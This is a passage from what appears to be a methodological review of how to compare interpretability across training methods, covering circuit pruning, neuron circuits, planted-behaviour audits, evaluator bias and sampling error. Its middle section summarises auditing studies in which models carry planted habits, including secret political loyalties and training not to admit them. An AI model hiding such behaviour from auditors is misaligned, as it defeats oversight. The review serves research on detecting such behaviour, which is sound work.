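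Normalisation may be one reason such small circuits succeed. Before the final prediction, the model rescales its activations to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each push the activations by 0.3 towards the right answer, and the activations have a total length of 10. After rescaling to length 1, the combined push is 3/10, or 0.3. If pruning leaves only one of these nodes and the total length falls to 0.5, that node's push after rescaling is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which is twice the combined push of all ten before pruning. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. But this didn't solve the problem, since the circuits then did better on same-gender prompts in one sparse model and worse in another.

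To guard against such errors, Gao and colleagues used mean ablation and checked that deleting a circuit from the full model ruins its performance. They also used the bracket-counting circuit to predict, correctly, that the full model would fail on long lists, and similarly capable dense models failed on such lists too. This is good evidence that the model really uses the algorithm they found. But they studied only three circuits in such detail, while the factor of 16 comes from pruning on all 20 tasks. They also acknowledge that their circuits don't pass stricter tests, such as replacing each removed node with any value it takes on the training text.

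Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is a bad idea, and suggests repeating the size comparison with a method that finds faithful circuits. One comment under the post proposes such a method. After the researcher chooses the nodes to keep, an adversary chooses which of the others to remove, trying to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only because the removed nodes happen to cancel out would fail this test.

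The flaw could also affect the two models in a comparison unequally. Drori's widest sparse model had 32 times as many residual channels as the dense one, so the search had many more combinations to choose from and might find lucky circuits more easily. Pruning both models on the nonsense task would show whether this happens. Pruning copies with random weights would be another check, since earlier studies that Drori cites got good performance on vision tasks just by masking parts of random networks.

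### Neuron circuits in an ordinary model

A comparison also depends on measuring the ordinary model well. Until recently, many researchers believed that circuits made of neurons had to be large, so they used SAE features instead. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that much of the apparent difference in size came from how researchers measured neuron circuits.

They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Let m be how much the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. They measured m for the full model (m_full), with only the circuit left (m_circuit), with only the circuit removed (m_rest), and with everything removed (m_none), using mean ablation each time. Then

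faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 4.5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything removed, 4.1 for the circuit alone and 0.7 for the rest of the model alone, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. Completeness matters because the rest of the model can sometimes do the task too, even when the circuit is sufficient.

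Earlier studies had used the MLP layer's outputs, which are mixtures of its neurons, as the units of a circuit. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced Integrated Gradients, the usual method for choosing neurons, with RelP. Both methods estimate each unit's effect from gradients and keep the units with the largest effects. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one calculation. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neuron circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features.

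The choice of units can therefore make an ordinary model look worse than a specially trained one. Gao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting neuron activations as nodes in their dense models. But they also counted the residual channels that each layer writes to, and these are the mixed outputs that made Arora's circuits so large. In a sparse model, a neuron can write to only a few channels, so the channels are more likely to be meaningful. Some of the 16-fold difference may therefore arise because sparse training aligns features with channels, not because it makes the computation simpler. That alignment is still useful to someone who reads the model channel by channel. To find out whether the computation itself is simpler, a researcher would have to measure each model in the units that give it the smallest faithful circuits.

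Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons can't be compared directly with the 12 nodes of the quotation-mark circuit, because the models and tasks are very different. Arora and colleagues also count a neuron separately at each position in the text, while Gao and colleagues count it once. A circuit with few neurons can also have many connections, or edges. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

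They acknowledge that their circuits are still too large for people to interpret easily. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 by hand. These formed six groups, such as one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Strengthening or suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's answer, mostly as the groups' descriptions suggested. This shows that parts of an ordinary model's circuit can be understood, but a person still had to choose which neurons to look at.

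### Describing one weight at a time

Each circuit also covers only a single task, and a part of it may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, instead examines when a single weight matters across text resembling the model's whole training data. The test changes only one weight, so it largely avoids the problems caused by deleting almost all of the model.

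They set a weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies and measured what share of the damage this repaired, which they call recovery. They then restored it only where the rule does not apply, which should repair almost nothing. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the share repaired in the second test. If the two shares are 0.9 and 0.05, the score is 0.9. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions doesn't count.

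The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose best rule scored at least 0.75. The last column uses the stricter test described earlier, based on ten new text samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

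Drori's two models make the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. On the text used to write the rules, the sparse model's share is less than twice the dense model's, but on the strictest test it is more than six times as large. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract of the same work, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. These figures match the middle column, where the difference is smaller than on the strictest test.

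Weights in dense models usually have tiny effects, which are harder to measure, so noise might explain some of the gap. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared only weights with effects of similar size. The choice of language model changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models.

Most of the rules check for particular tokens and rarely look beyond two or three neighbouring ones, so they can't express a condition like "inside an open string". Some weights that failed the test may have a clear role that such a rule can't describe. The rules also specify when a weight matters but not what it does. In Gao's sparse model, for example, different weights feeding one digit-detecting neuron matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, but we would still have to trace a circuit to explain what the model does with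 those numbers.

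## Testing whether an investigator can recover a planted behaviour

Someone who checks a model for unwanted behaviour doesn't know in advance what to look for, whereas a researcher measuring a circuit starts from a chosen task. The planted-behaviour test imitates the first situation. Researchers train the same harmless habit into several copies of a model, each by a different method, and give an investigator evidence about each copy's internals. The investigator, usually another language model, tries to name the habit. The researchers can score the guess because they know which habit they planted, but they can't do this for features a model learned on its own.

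### Three habits and seven training methods

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues used the test to compare training methods. They planted three habits. One was a set of eight false beliefs about baking, for instance that a cake needs a 450°F oven and butter straight from the freezer. The other two were a preference for Italian food and a tendency to bring up submarines when discussing military subjects.

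Six of their seven methods further train a finished model. Training on demonstrations teaches the model to imitate answers that show the habit. Training on documents teaches it to predict synthetic texts that describe the habit indirectly. Preference training (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the answer with the habit more likely relative to the one without it. The team ran each with the habit data alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

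The seventh method, integrated training, plants the habit during the preference training that developers often give a chat model anyway, so it needs no extra stage. The team changed or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs. They consider this method closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice.

With two base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, this makes 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five are submarine models trained on newly generated data, bringing the total to 61. The team later added 96 students, models trained on the outputs of other models that had the habits.

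### Matching how often the habit appears

Suppose method A's model recommends Italian food in 60% of its answers about dinner and method B's in 10%. Signs of the habit in the activations will probably be stronger in A's model, so an investigator may recover the habit more easily from that model just because it learned the habit more strongly. To compare the methods fairly, the team had to plant the habit equally strongly in both models.

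The researchers gave each model 435 prompts on which its planted habit could appear, and a language model judged whether each answer showed it. They then adjusted the learning rate and the number of training steps until the training methods produced each habit at similar rates. For the OLMo models in the main comparison, the final rates were 23% to 31% for cakes, 9% to 15% for Italian food, and 75% to 81% for submarines. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, no directly trained model in the main comparison showed its habit more than 1% of the time. Rates can be compared only between models with the same habit. Planting also doesn't account for all of the submarine rate, since the original OLMo already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers on military subjects.

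The team also checked whether an investigator could guess the habit from ordinary answers to unrelated questions. If so, success would not depend on the internal evidence. Investigators rarely could, except with the two OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the team left those two models out of the main comparison.

### Four ways to read the models

By default, all four techniques start from the difference between the trained model's activations and those of an earlier version without the habit. The team ran both models on the same texts, which had nothing to do with the habit.

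An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. The team asked it general questions about what the differences contained and gave its answers to the investigator, 250 at a time. The score is the share of verdicts in which judges who knew the planted behaviour accepted the investigator's guess.

Steering adds the difference to the model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions, as strongly as possible without making the text incoherent. If the difference encodes the Italian food habit, a bedtime story might repeatedly mention pasta. The investigator compares steered and ordinary answers to guess the planted behaviour, and a grader rates the guess from 1 to 5.

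The logit lens turns the difference into words by applying the step that normally converts a model's final activations into next-token probabilities. A judge marks which of the 100 most likely tokens are relevant to the habit, and the score is their combined probability. The Jacobian lens does the same after applying an average linear approximation of the remaining layers. A high score on either lens doesn't guarantee that an investigator would identify the habit, because the judge already knows it, and seeing that "periscope" fits a submarine habit is much easier than inferring the habit from a list containing "periscope".

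Judges can also accept tokens or guesses by accident. To estimate how often this happens, the team had the judge for one habit score models with a different habit. They used the results as a noise floor and did not count scores below it as evidence.

### Large differences at equal behaviour

The table shows the logit-lens scores of the OLMo models, taking the higher of the last two layers for each.

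| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Preferences, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Preferences, habit data alone | 0.07% | 0.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, habit data alone | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | left out |
| Documents, habit data alone | 2.4% | 0.02% | left out |

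For submarines, relevant tokens received 68.7% of the probability after training on demonstrations alone and 3.4% after integrated training, although the model with integrated training showed the habit slightly more often. The ranking of the training methods also depends on the habit, since training on documents gave the clearest signal for cakes but almost none for Italian food. Many logit-lens scores fell below the noise floor, so the ranking of the smallest values means little.

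The choice of layer can also reverse a ranking. The submarine model trained on demonstrations alone has the highest score of its group in the last layer and the lowest, 0.3%, in the layer before it. Szablewski and colleagues report each model's score in its best layer. This avoids penalising a model whose habit shows up in an unusual layer, but an investigator who doesn't know the habit can't tell which layer is best.

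Integrated training produced the most consistent result, with its models having essentially the lowest or second-lowest scores with the oracle and steering for every habit and both base models. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food. The other training methods ranked similarly in OLMo and Gemma for some habits, such as Italian food, and quite differently for others, such as cakes.

Recovery was lower for the students, with an average oracle score of 16.3% compared with 41.1% for directly trained models, although the students showed the habits about as often as the models they had learned from. The average fell for every habit and both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. The team suggests that habits may be easy to recover from directly trained models partly because of unnatural writing in their training data, which a student never sees. Another possibility is that a student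 also picks up the general style of the model it copies, since the two always had different base models, and that this style hides the habit in the activation difference. Copying doesn't always lower recovery. Students of models that had received the habit only as a written instruction scored much higher, although some of them also brought up the habit on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary answers.

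Changing only the training data also had a large effect. When the team planted the submarine habit using newly generated questions and answers, the models were harder to interpret with every technique and training method tried, though by widely varying amounts. The models in this comparison were less closely matched in how often they showed the habit. One showed it in 68% of its answers and its original counterpart in 77%, but most pairs were closer. A claim about "training on demonstrations" may therefore hold only for one set of demonstrations.

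The order of the training data mattered much less. Across three orderings of the cake data, scores for the same method were usually close, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the gaps between methods. But the cake habit was hard to recover with most methods, and scores that are all near zero can't vary much. Repeating the experiment with the submarine data would be a better check.

### What equal habit rates leave unequal

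Two models can show a habit equally often and still differ in other ways that affect the score. Szablewski and colleagues suspected this when they first published their results. For example, the OLMo models with the Italian food habit had extra training on between 224 and 3,904 examples.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 19 of the OLMo models and found that some training methods had also damaged general ability more than others. In one pair of cake models with the same habit rate, one answered ordinary questions normally and the other kept repeating itself. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to have higher logit-lens scores for their habit (correlation 0.76). So part of the apparent difference in interpretability may be due to how much the training damaged each model.

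They found a similar pattern in another set of 80 models, each trained to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They then used preference training to teach the same rules to new copies. An investigator with the logit lens improved most at recovering the rule in the copies that gained most in general ability over the originals. This is stronger evidence than the first correlation because each copy shares a rule with its original, but the retraining changed more than ability.

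The relation between a model's general ability and how much of a planted behaviour can be recovered can go in either direction. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in medical models, the Jacobian lens recovered more of a racial bias from models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but less of a gender bias from models that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). No single correction for ability would work in both cases, so matching models on general ability as well as on the planted behaviour is safer.

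### Small models and harmless habits

Models with one billion parameters are far smaller than the ones people most want to audit, and a fondness for Italian food is much simpler than deception. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge both limits and think their models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours that were more worrying, such as a secret political loyalty, in versions of a larger model with 70 billion parameters. It also trained these models not to admit to the behaviour. A language model investigated each one by talking to it, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With the milder of two kinds of training against confession, tools that use internal evidence raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents,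 but made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. With the stricter kind, these tools slightly lowered the success rate on both.

The effect of training method is therefore not limited to tiny models. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match how strongly the models showed each behaviour, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference comes from strength. They also found that the best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Overall success was 58.0% with a tool that generated many varied text openings for the model to continue, compared with 35.5% for ordinary conversation. Recovering a behaviour with an internal tool is evidence about a model's internals only if the same investigator does worse by asking the model questions.

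### Whether unrelated data hides a habit

The results on mixed data conflict with earlier work. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents made the facts much harder to read from activation differences. With equal amounts of each, their investigators averaged no higher than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the broad topic.

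Szablewski and colleagues also mixed in unrelated data in equal amounts, but found no consistent effect. In eight oracle comparisons between OLMo models trained with and without mixing, it clearly lowered recovery in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. Logit lens results tended moderately towards lower recovery with mixing, although many of the comparisons were too noisy to use.

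One difference between the studies is that Minder and colleagues did not hold behaviour equal. As they added web text, the models also believed the false facts less firmly. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the readable trace almost completely but also weakened the belief. In the other two models, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the belief weakened much less but the traces still shrank, so weaker learning probably explains only part of the shrinkage.

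The experiments also overlap less than they seem to. Minder and colleagues tested mixing only with documents, and only two of the eight oracle comparisons involve documents. The unrelated data also differed, because Szablewski's team mixed web text into the documents but used question-and-answer data for the other methods. They later found that about 36% of the question-and-answer data were duplicates, so it was less varied than they had intended. Someone could settle the disagreement by repeating the experiment with documents and training a model on each mixture until the facts are equally firmly implanted in every model.

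Mixing in chat data can also leave its own traces. In Wang and colleagues' medical models, it made the written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Even without mixing, the medical models had almost no readable trace in their activations, so there was little to remove, and Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing unless there is another reason for it. That advice may not apply to training on documents, which did leave a trace in the cake models they retested.

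### Interpretability or a trace of fine-tuning

These traces raise doubts about what the test measures. Narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow set of examples, differs from the broad training that companies use. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) points out that the training loss ignores most of what the model does outside those examples, so unusual behaviour can develop there. A model might then carry signs of cake baking in its activations whatever it is processing.

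Minder and colleagues found traces of the training in the activations of 33 narrowly trained models, even on unrelated text. They averaged the differences in activations before and after training over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. An investigator with this evidence and five questions identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator with 50 questions but without the evidence did so for 39%. Broad chat training left little or no such trace.

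The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. In three of these models, the team replaced the activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. All three then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. A model could probably keep much of the habit without the trace.

Szablewski's team also measured their models' activations on unrelated texts, so their scores depend on how much the planted behaviour affects activations where it is irrelevant. A model that represents submarines only when the subject is military would score low, even if its reasoning about submarines were clear. The low scores after integrated training fit this explanation, since examples of the behaviour made up only a small part of a broad dataset. If so, integrated training may have less effect on activations for unrelated texts without making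 the model's computation harder to understand.

The results also depend on having an earlier version of the model to subtract. Without that subtraction, the logit-lens score for the submarine model trained only on demonstrations fell from 68.7% to about 0.001%. With the oracle, the Italian food models' scores differed greatly when the team subtracted the earlier version, but were roughly equal when it didn't. The large differences between training methods are thus mostly differences in how readable the change from the earlier version is. That is useful to a developer who has both versions, but an outside auditor may have only the finished model, or an earlier version that already has the habit.

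Reading the models on relevant texts would bring the test closer to measuring interpretability. The team did this in a side experiment with sparse autoencoder features, again subtracting the earlier version. On general prompts, only one of 12 Gemma models rose above the noise floor, and only barely. On military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models did. Of the seven Italian food models, only one did so on food prompts, and on only one of two measures. But anyone who picks military prompts already knows half of the answer. A fairer test would include a few military prompts among hundreds on other subjects, so that the investigator has to find both the subject and the habit.

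## Controlling evaluator bias and sampling error

Most interpretability scores, unlike those from the planted-behaviour test, have no right answer to check an evaluator against. An evaluator that overrates every model equally does little harm to a comparison, but one that overrates the features a particular training method tends to produce can determine which model scores higher. Scoring more units doesn't reduce this bias, because the extra scores share it.

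### Concept lists that suit one model

Network Dissection takes its concepts from the Broden dataset, which lacks many of the animal species that an ImageNet classifier learns to recognise. A network trained on scenes may therefore score higher than one trained on ImageNet, even if people would understand both equally well.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared ways of describing neurons in two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They used the image-text model SigLIP to estimate which images show the described concept, then correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. With descriptions from Network Dissection, the average correlation was 0.12 for ResNet-50 and 0.03 for the transformer. With descriptions chosen from ImageNet's own labels, the averages were 0.18 and 0.27, which reverses the order of the two models. Part of the reversal may occur because Network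 Dissection is designed for activation maps, and the transformer's neurons had only one value per image.

Evaluators can check for this by repeating the comparison with a second list of concepts closer to the other model's training labels. If the models' ranking changes, the first result depended at least partly on the choice of list.

### Evaluators related to a model they judge

In the describing task, Colin and colleagues used a CLIP model to measure how well people's descriptions matched a feature's images. The same version of CLIP was one of the six models being compared, so it was scoring descriptions of its own features. To check for bias, the team rescored all 4,470 descriptions with six other image-text models. Across descriptions, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.94 according to the paper's text, but 0.70 to 0.91 according to its results table. The table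 below gives the median scores from the original scorer and two of the others. Each scorer has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Scorer | ViT-S | ViT-B | CLIP | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.260 | 0.259 | 0.253 |
| SigLIP | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| BLIP | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.370 | 0.372 | 0.264 |

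(The paper's main results give CLIP 0.266 with the original scorer.)

The two supervised models came first with all seven scorers, and SigLIP came last even when SigLIP was the scorer. The supervised lead therefore doesn't come from one scorer's bias towards related models. CLIP's rank depended more on the scorer. It led both DINO models by a small margin with the four CLIP-style scorers, roughly tied with the better DINO model with the two SigLIP scorers, and fell well below both with BLIP. We would expect this if CLIP-style scorers were biased towards CLIP's features, although BLIP could also be biased against them.

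The high correlations don't rule out such a bias. They pool the descriptions for all six models, so they can stay high even if one model's features all score slightly too low. They also can't reveal a bias that the seven scorers share. The scorers all learned from images paired with text and may give higher scores to things people often write about, such as the main object in a photograph, which would probably help the supervised models. Asking people to match the descriptions to images would be a more independent check.

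Scores based on image similarity have the same problem, because some embedding models place all images close together. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between images as 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. The MonoSemanticity score was higher when the evaluator had a higher average, whichever network's features were scored. When each model served as its own evaluator, CLIP came first in all 18 settings. With their own score, which needs no embedding model, CLIP came first in 13 and BLIP2 in five, and the gaps were smaller.

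Using one evaluator for every model removes most of this problem. Where that isn't possible, the researcher can score random groups of images for each model and use the result as that model's baseline. Suppose one feature scores 0.60 with CLIP as the evaluator and another scores 0.40 with DINOv3. If random groups score 0.52 and 0.07, the first feature is only 0.08 above its baseline, while the second is 0.33 above. Changing the evaluator is also less of a concern when all the scores come from one model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* found very similar patterns with CLIP and DINOv2 as evaluators, but only in how the settings of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) affect the score.

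Language models also tend to overrate models similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models mark other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Leaving the judge out of the comparison is therefore not enough to remove this bias.

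One reason for evaluator bias is that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own, so no fixed correction would suit every judge.

All of this concerns answers to questions. Explanation scores should be less affected, because the scorer usually reads web text rather than the model's own output. The risk is greater when an evaluator does read that output, as in steering. Using judges from several model families helps there, but researchers should also test each judge on cases with a known answer.

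### Features that are hard to put into words

Most automated scores for language models require a written description of the feature, which assumes that people can put an interpretable feature into words. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn that describing a visual feature in text can lose whatever is hard to verbalise. If method A's features mostly represent objects and method B's mostly represent shapes or arrangements, a language model may score A higher even if people recognise both kinds equally well.

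*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* uses a test that needs no feature descriptions. The evaluator looks for the one passage that doesn't activate a feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on this test correlated with people's at 0.84, although people generally found the features easier. If method A leads on a description-based score but not on this test, its features may only be easier to describe.

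A second language model is also a limited check on the first. In the same study, the four larger language models correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.91, but with people at only 0.77 to 0.84. Noise may explain the difference, since people saw 10 to 20 trials per feature and the models saw 100. But the models may also share habits that people don't have, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of whether people understand the features. Even a small group of human raters can help distinguish these explanations.

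### Raters who know which model is which

A rater who expects method A to give clearer features may judge its features more leniently. Blinding prevents this by hiding where each feature came from. Elhage and colleagues used blinding when they rated neurons from SoLU and ordinary models.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues used blinding to compare three ways of producing images that explain a feature. Four people and two language models rated sets of four images for 100 random features on a scale of 1 to 4, without being told which method had made each set.

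| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS (the team's own) | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS came first with every kind of rater. Of the other two, Gemini rated MACO clearly higher, while people and GPT-5.4 rated them about equally. If the team had used only one language model as the judge, it could have reported a difference that people didn't see.

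Removing the labels doesn't always hide the source. EnergyDPS produces images that look like natural photographs, and MACO often leaves visible artefacts, so a rater could learn to tell them apart. Raters comparing training methods could also recognize a model if, for example, its heatmaps were always more diffuse. Researchers can mix the models in random order and ask raters at the end to guess which features came from the same model; accurate guesses mean the blinding failed.

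### Which units to score

A fair evaluator can still give a misleading result if the sampled units don't represent the model. A random sample shows how interpretable the average unit is, while a sample chosen by importance shows how interpretable the units that drive the predictions are. Choosing the clearest units shows only how interpretable the model is at its best.

Selection can also favour a model because of its size. Suppose the units of two layers have the same distribution of scores, a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If a researcher scores only the best 20 units in each, they will average about 0.71 in a layer of 100 units and 0.86 in a layer of 1,000. The wider layer seems much clearer, although a randomly chosen unit is, on average, equally clear in both.

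Filters can have a similar effect. Colin and colleagues excluded features that fired on more than 10% of image patches, which removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per model. If one training method produces more of these features, and they are hard to understand, excluding them will raise its score. Reporting the result with and without the filter would show whether this matters.

### The forward-forward case

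Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022 as an alternative to backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight should change. Backpropagation sends an error signal back through the whole network, while forward-forward trains each layer separately to be strongly active on "positive" inputs and weakly active on "negative" ones. Some researchers hope that such local learning, which is closer to how brains might learn, will also produce neurons that each respond to one concept.

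*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three-layer networks that take CLIP's image vectors as input. Each layer has a separate group of neurons for each broad category of image. A positive input is the sum of two image vectors from the same category, and a negative input is the sum of two from different categories.

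For each neuron, the team found the 20 images that activated it most and used CLIP to measure how similar those images were to each other. They kept the 20 neurons per layer with the most similar images. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote a caption for each image and one sentence explaining what a neuron's images had in common. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash judged from the captions whether each image fitted the explanation. On average, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 82.9% of the images and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 82.4%. The paper gives these results for 430 neurons, but taking 20 from each layer of two three-layer networks would give only 120.

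The main problem is that the team selected neurons for having similar top images and then scored them on the same images. This makes high scores likely, whatever the other neurons are like. The evaluation also measured only recall, so a vague explanation could score well. Testing each explanation on another neuron's images would show how often this happens.

The second judge adds less than it seems to. Gemini read captions and explanations that GPT-5.4-mini had written, so it couldn't correct anything the captions left out. The judges gave the same verdict 91% of the time, but because both accepted about 83% of images, they would have agreed 71% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

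kappa = (0.91 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.69

This is fairly good agreement about whether a sentence fits a caption, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds only to what the sentence describes.

Tang and colleagues did not score a network trained by backpropagation. They compared the two methods only on accuracy, using separate networks trained from scratch, and backpropagation was ahead on all four datasets, by 0.4 points on the easiest and 12 to 23 points on the others. The 0.83 is therefore evidence that their method can produce some neurons whose strongest images share a theme, but not that forward-forward training produces more of them than backpropagation does. CLIP's vectors already place similar images close together, so even an untrained network that takes them as input might have some coherent neurons.

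In *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023), Tosato, Basile and colleagues included the missing control: networks trained by backpropagation on the same objective. The forward-forward networks represented each category with a small group of active neurons, and similar groups appeared in the backpropagation networks, so the objective may matter more than the local learning rule. A fair test of the 2026 method would be to train the same architecture on the same categories and objective by backpropagation, then score a random sample of neurons from both networks on new images.

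### More units or more responses per unit

A random sample of units also produces some error by chance. The standard error measures how much a model's average would typically vary if the researcher repeated the study with new units and new responses. With n units and r responses to each, it is

standard error = √(b²/n + w²/(nr))

where b is the spread between the units' true scores and w² is the average variance of single responses to the same unit. More responses per unit reduce only the second term, while more units reduce both.

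Suppose people are right 80% of the time on average, and the standard deviation of accuracy across units is 0.15. If answers are scored as right or wrong, the within-unit variance w² is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.15², or 0.1375. With 2,520 responses in total, the standard error is about 0.018 for 84 units with 30 responses each, and about 0.008 for 2,520 units with one response each. Collecting unlimited responses on the 84 units would only reduce their standard error from 0.018 to about 0.016.

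A comparison of two models includes the error in both averages. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points with 84 units per model, and about 2.2 points with 2,520 units per model and one response per unit. However, one response gives almost no information about an individual unit, so a researcher who wants to know whether one model has more very unclear units needs several responses to each unit.

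Colin and colleagues also chose breadth, after a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the pilot data and compared each sample's average with the average for all 80 neurons, 0.556. The spread of the sample averages was 0.029 with 10 neurons, 0.014 with 30 and 0.006 with 60. They conclude that 60 neurons are enough to closely match the 80-neuron average.

This reference is the average of the 80 pilot neurons, so a sample of 60, which contains three quarters of them, has to come out close to it. The pilot figures are consistent with a spread of about 0.1 between neurons. At that spread, an estimate of the average for all of DINOv2's neurons would have a standard error of about 0.013 from 60 neurons and about 0.011 from all 80. Breadth is still the better choice according to the formula, but a 60-neuron estimate is about half as precise as it appears in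 the pilot.

### Cutting the cost of human judgments

Some measures need judgments on many inputs for each unit. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to measure how well a description matches a neuron's activations across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 for one description. A small random sample doesn't work either. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a sample of 90 has a 91% chance of missing it.

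Importance sampling shows raters the most informative images more often, then corrects for the uneven sampling. The team used SigLIP to predict which images contain the concept, and gave a higher probability to images where both the prediction and the neuron's activation were far from average. Each label is weighted in inverse proportion to how much the procedure favoured its image, so an image that is 20 times as likely to appear as under random sampling gets a twentieth of the weight. If SigLIP's predictions are poor, the estimate becomes less precise but isn't systematically biased towards them. The method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels.

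Raters also make mistakes, and the team estimated an error rate of 13%. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 images show a concept, a typical rater will mark about 9 of them correctly and about 129 others by mistake. Random errors like these affect the results for rare concepts most, so they could disadvantage a training method that produces more specific features.

The team combined the ratings with Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior probability that the image contains the concept. If the prior is 1% and two raters say yes, the probability rises to 31%. If SigLIP's guess sets the prior at 50%, the same two ratings raise it to 98%. Using SigLIP's guesses as priors cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. The study covered five descriptions of each of 100 random neurons in two models, and the two methods together reduced its estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

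Unlike importance sampling, this second step can carry SigLIP's bias into the result. With the 1% prior, the best descriptions matched ResNet-50's neurons slightly better than the transformer's (0.178 vs. 0.151). With SigLIP's guesses, they matched the transformer's better (0.238 vs. 0.211). Both gaps could be due to chance, and the team was comparing ways of writing descriptions, not models. In a comparison of training methods, it would be safer to also report the result without SigLIP's guesses.

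### Why one trained network is not enough

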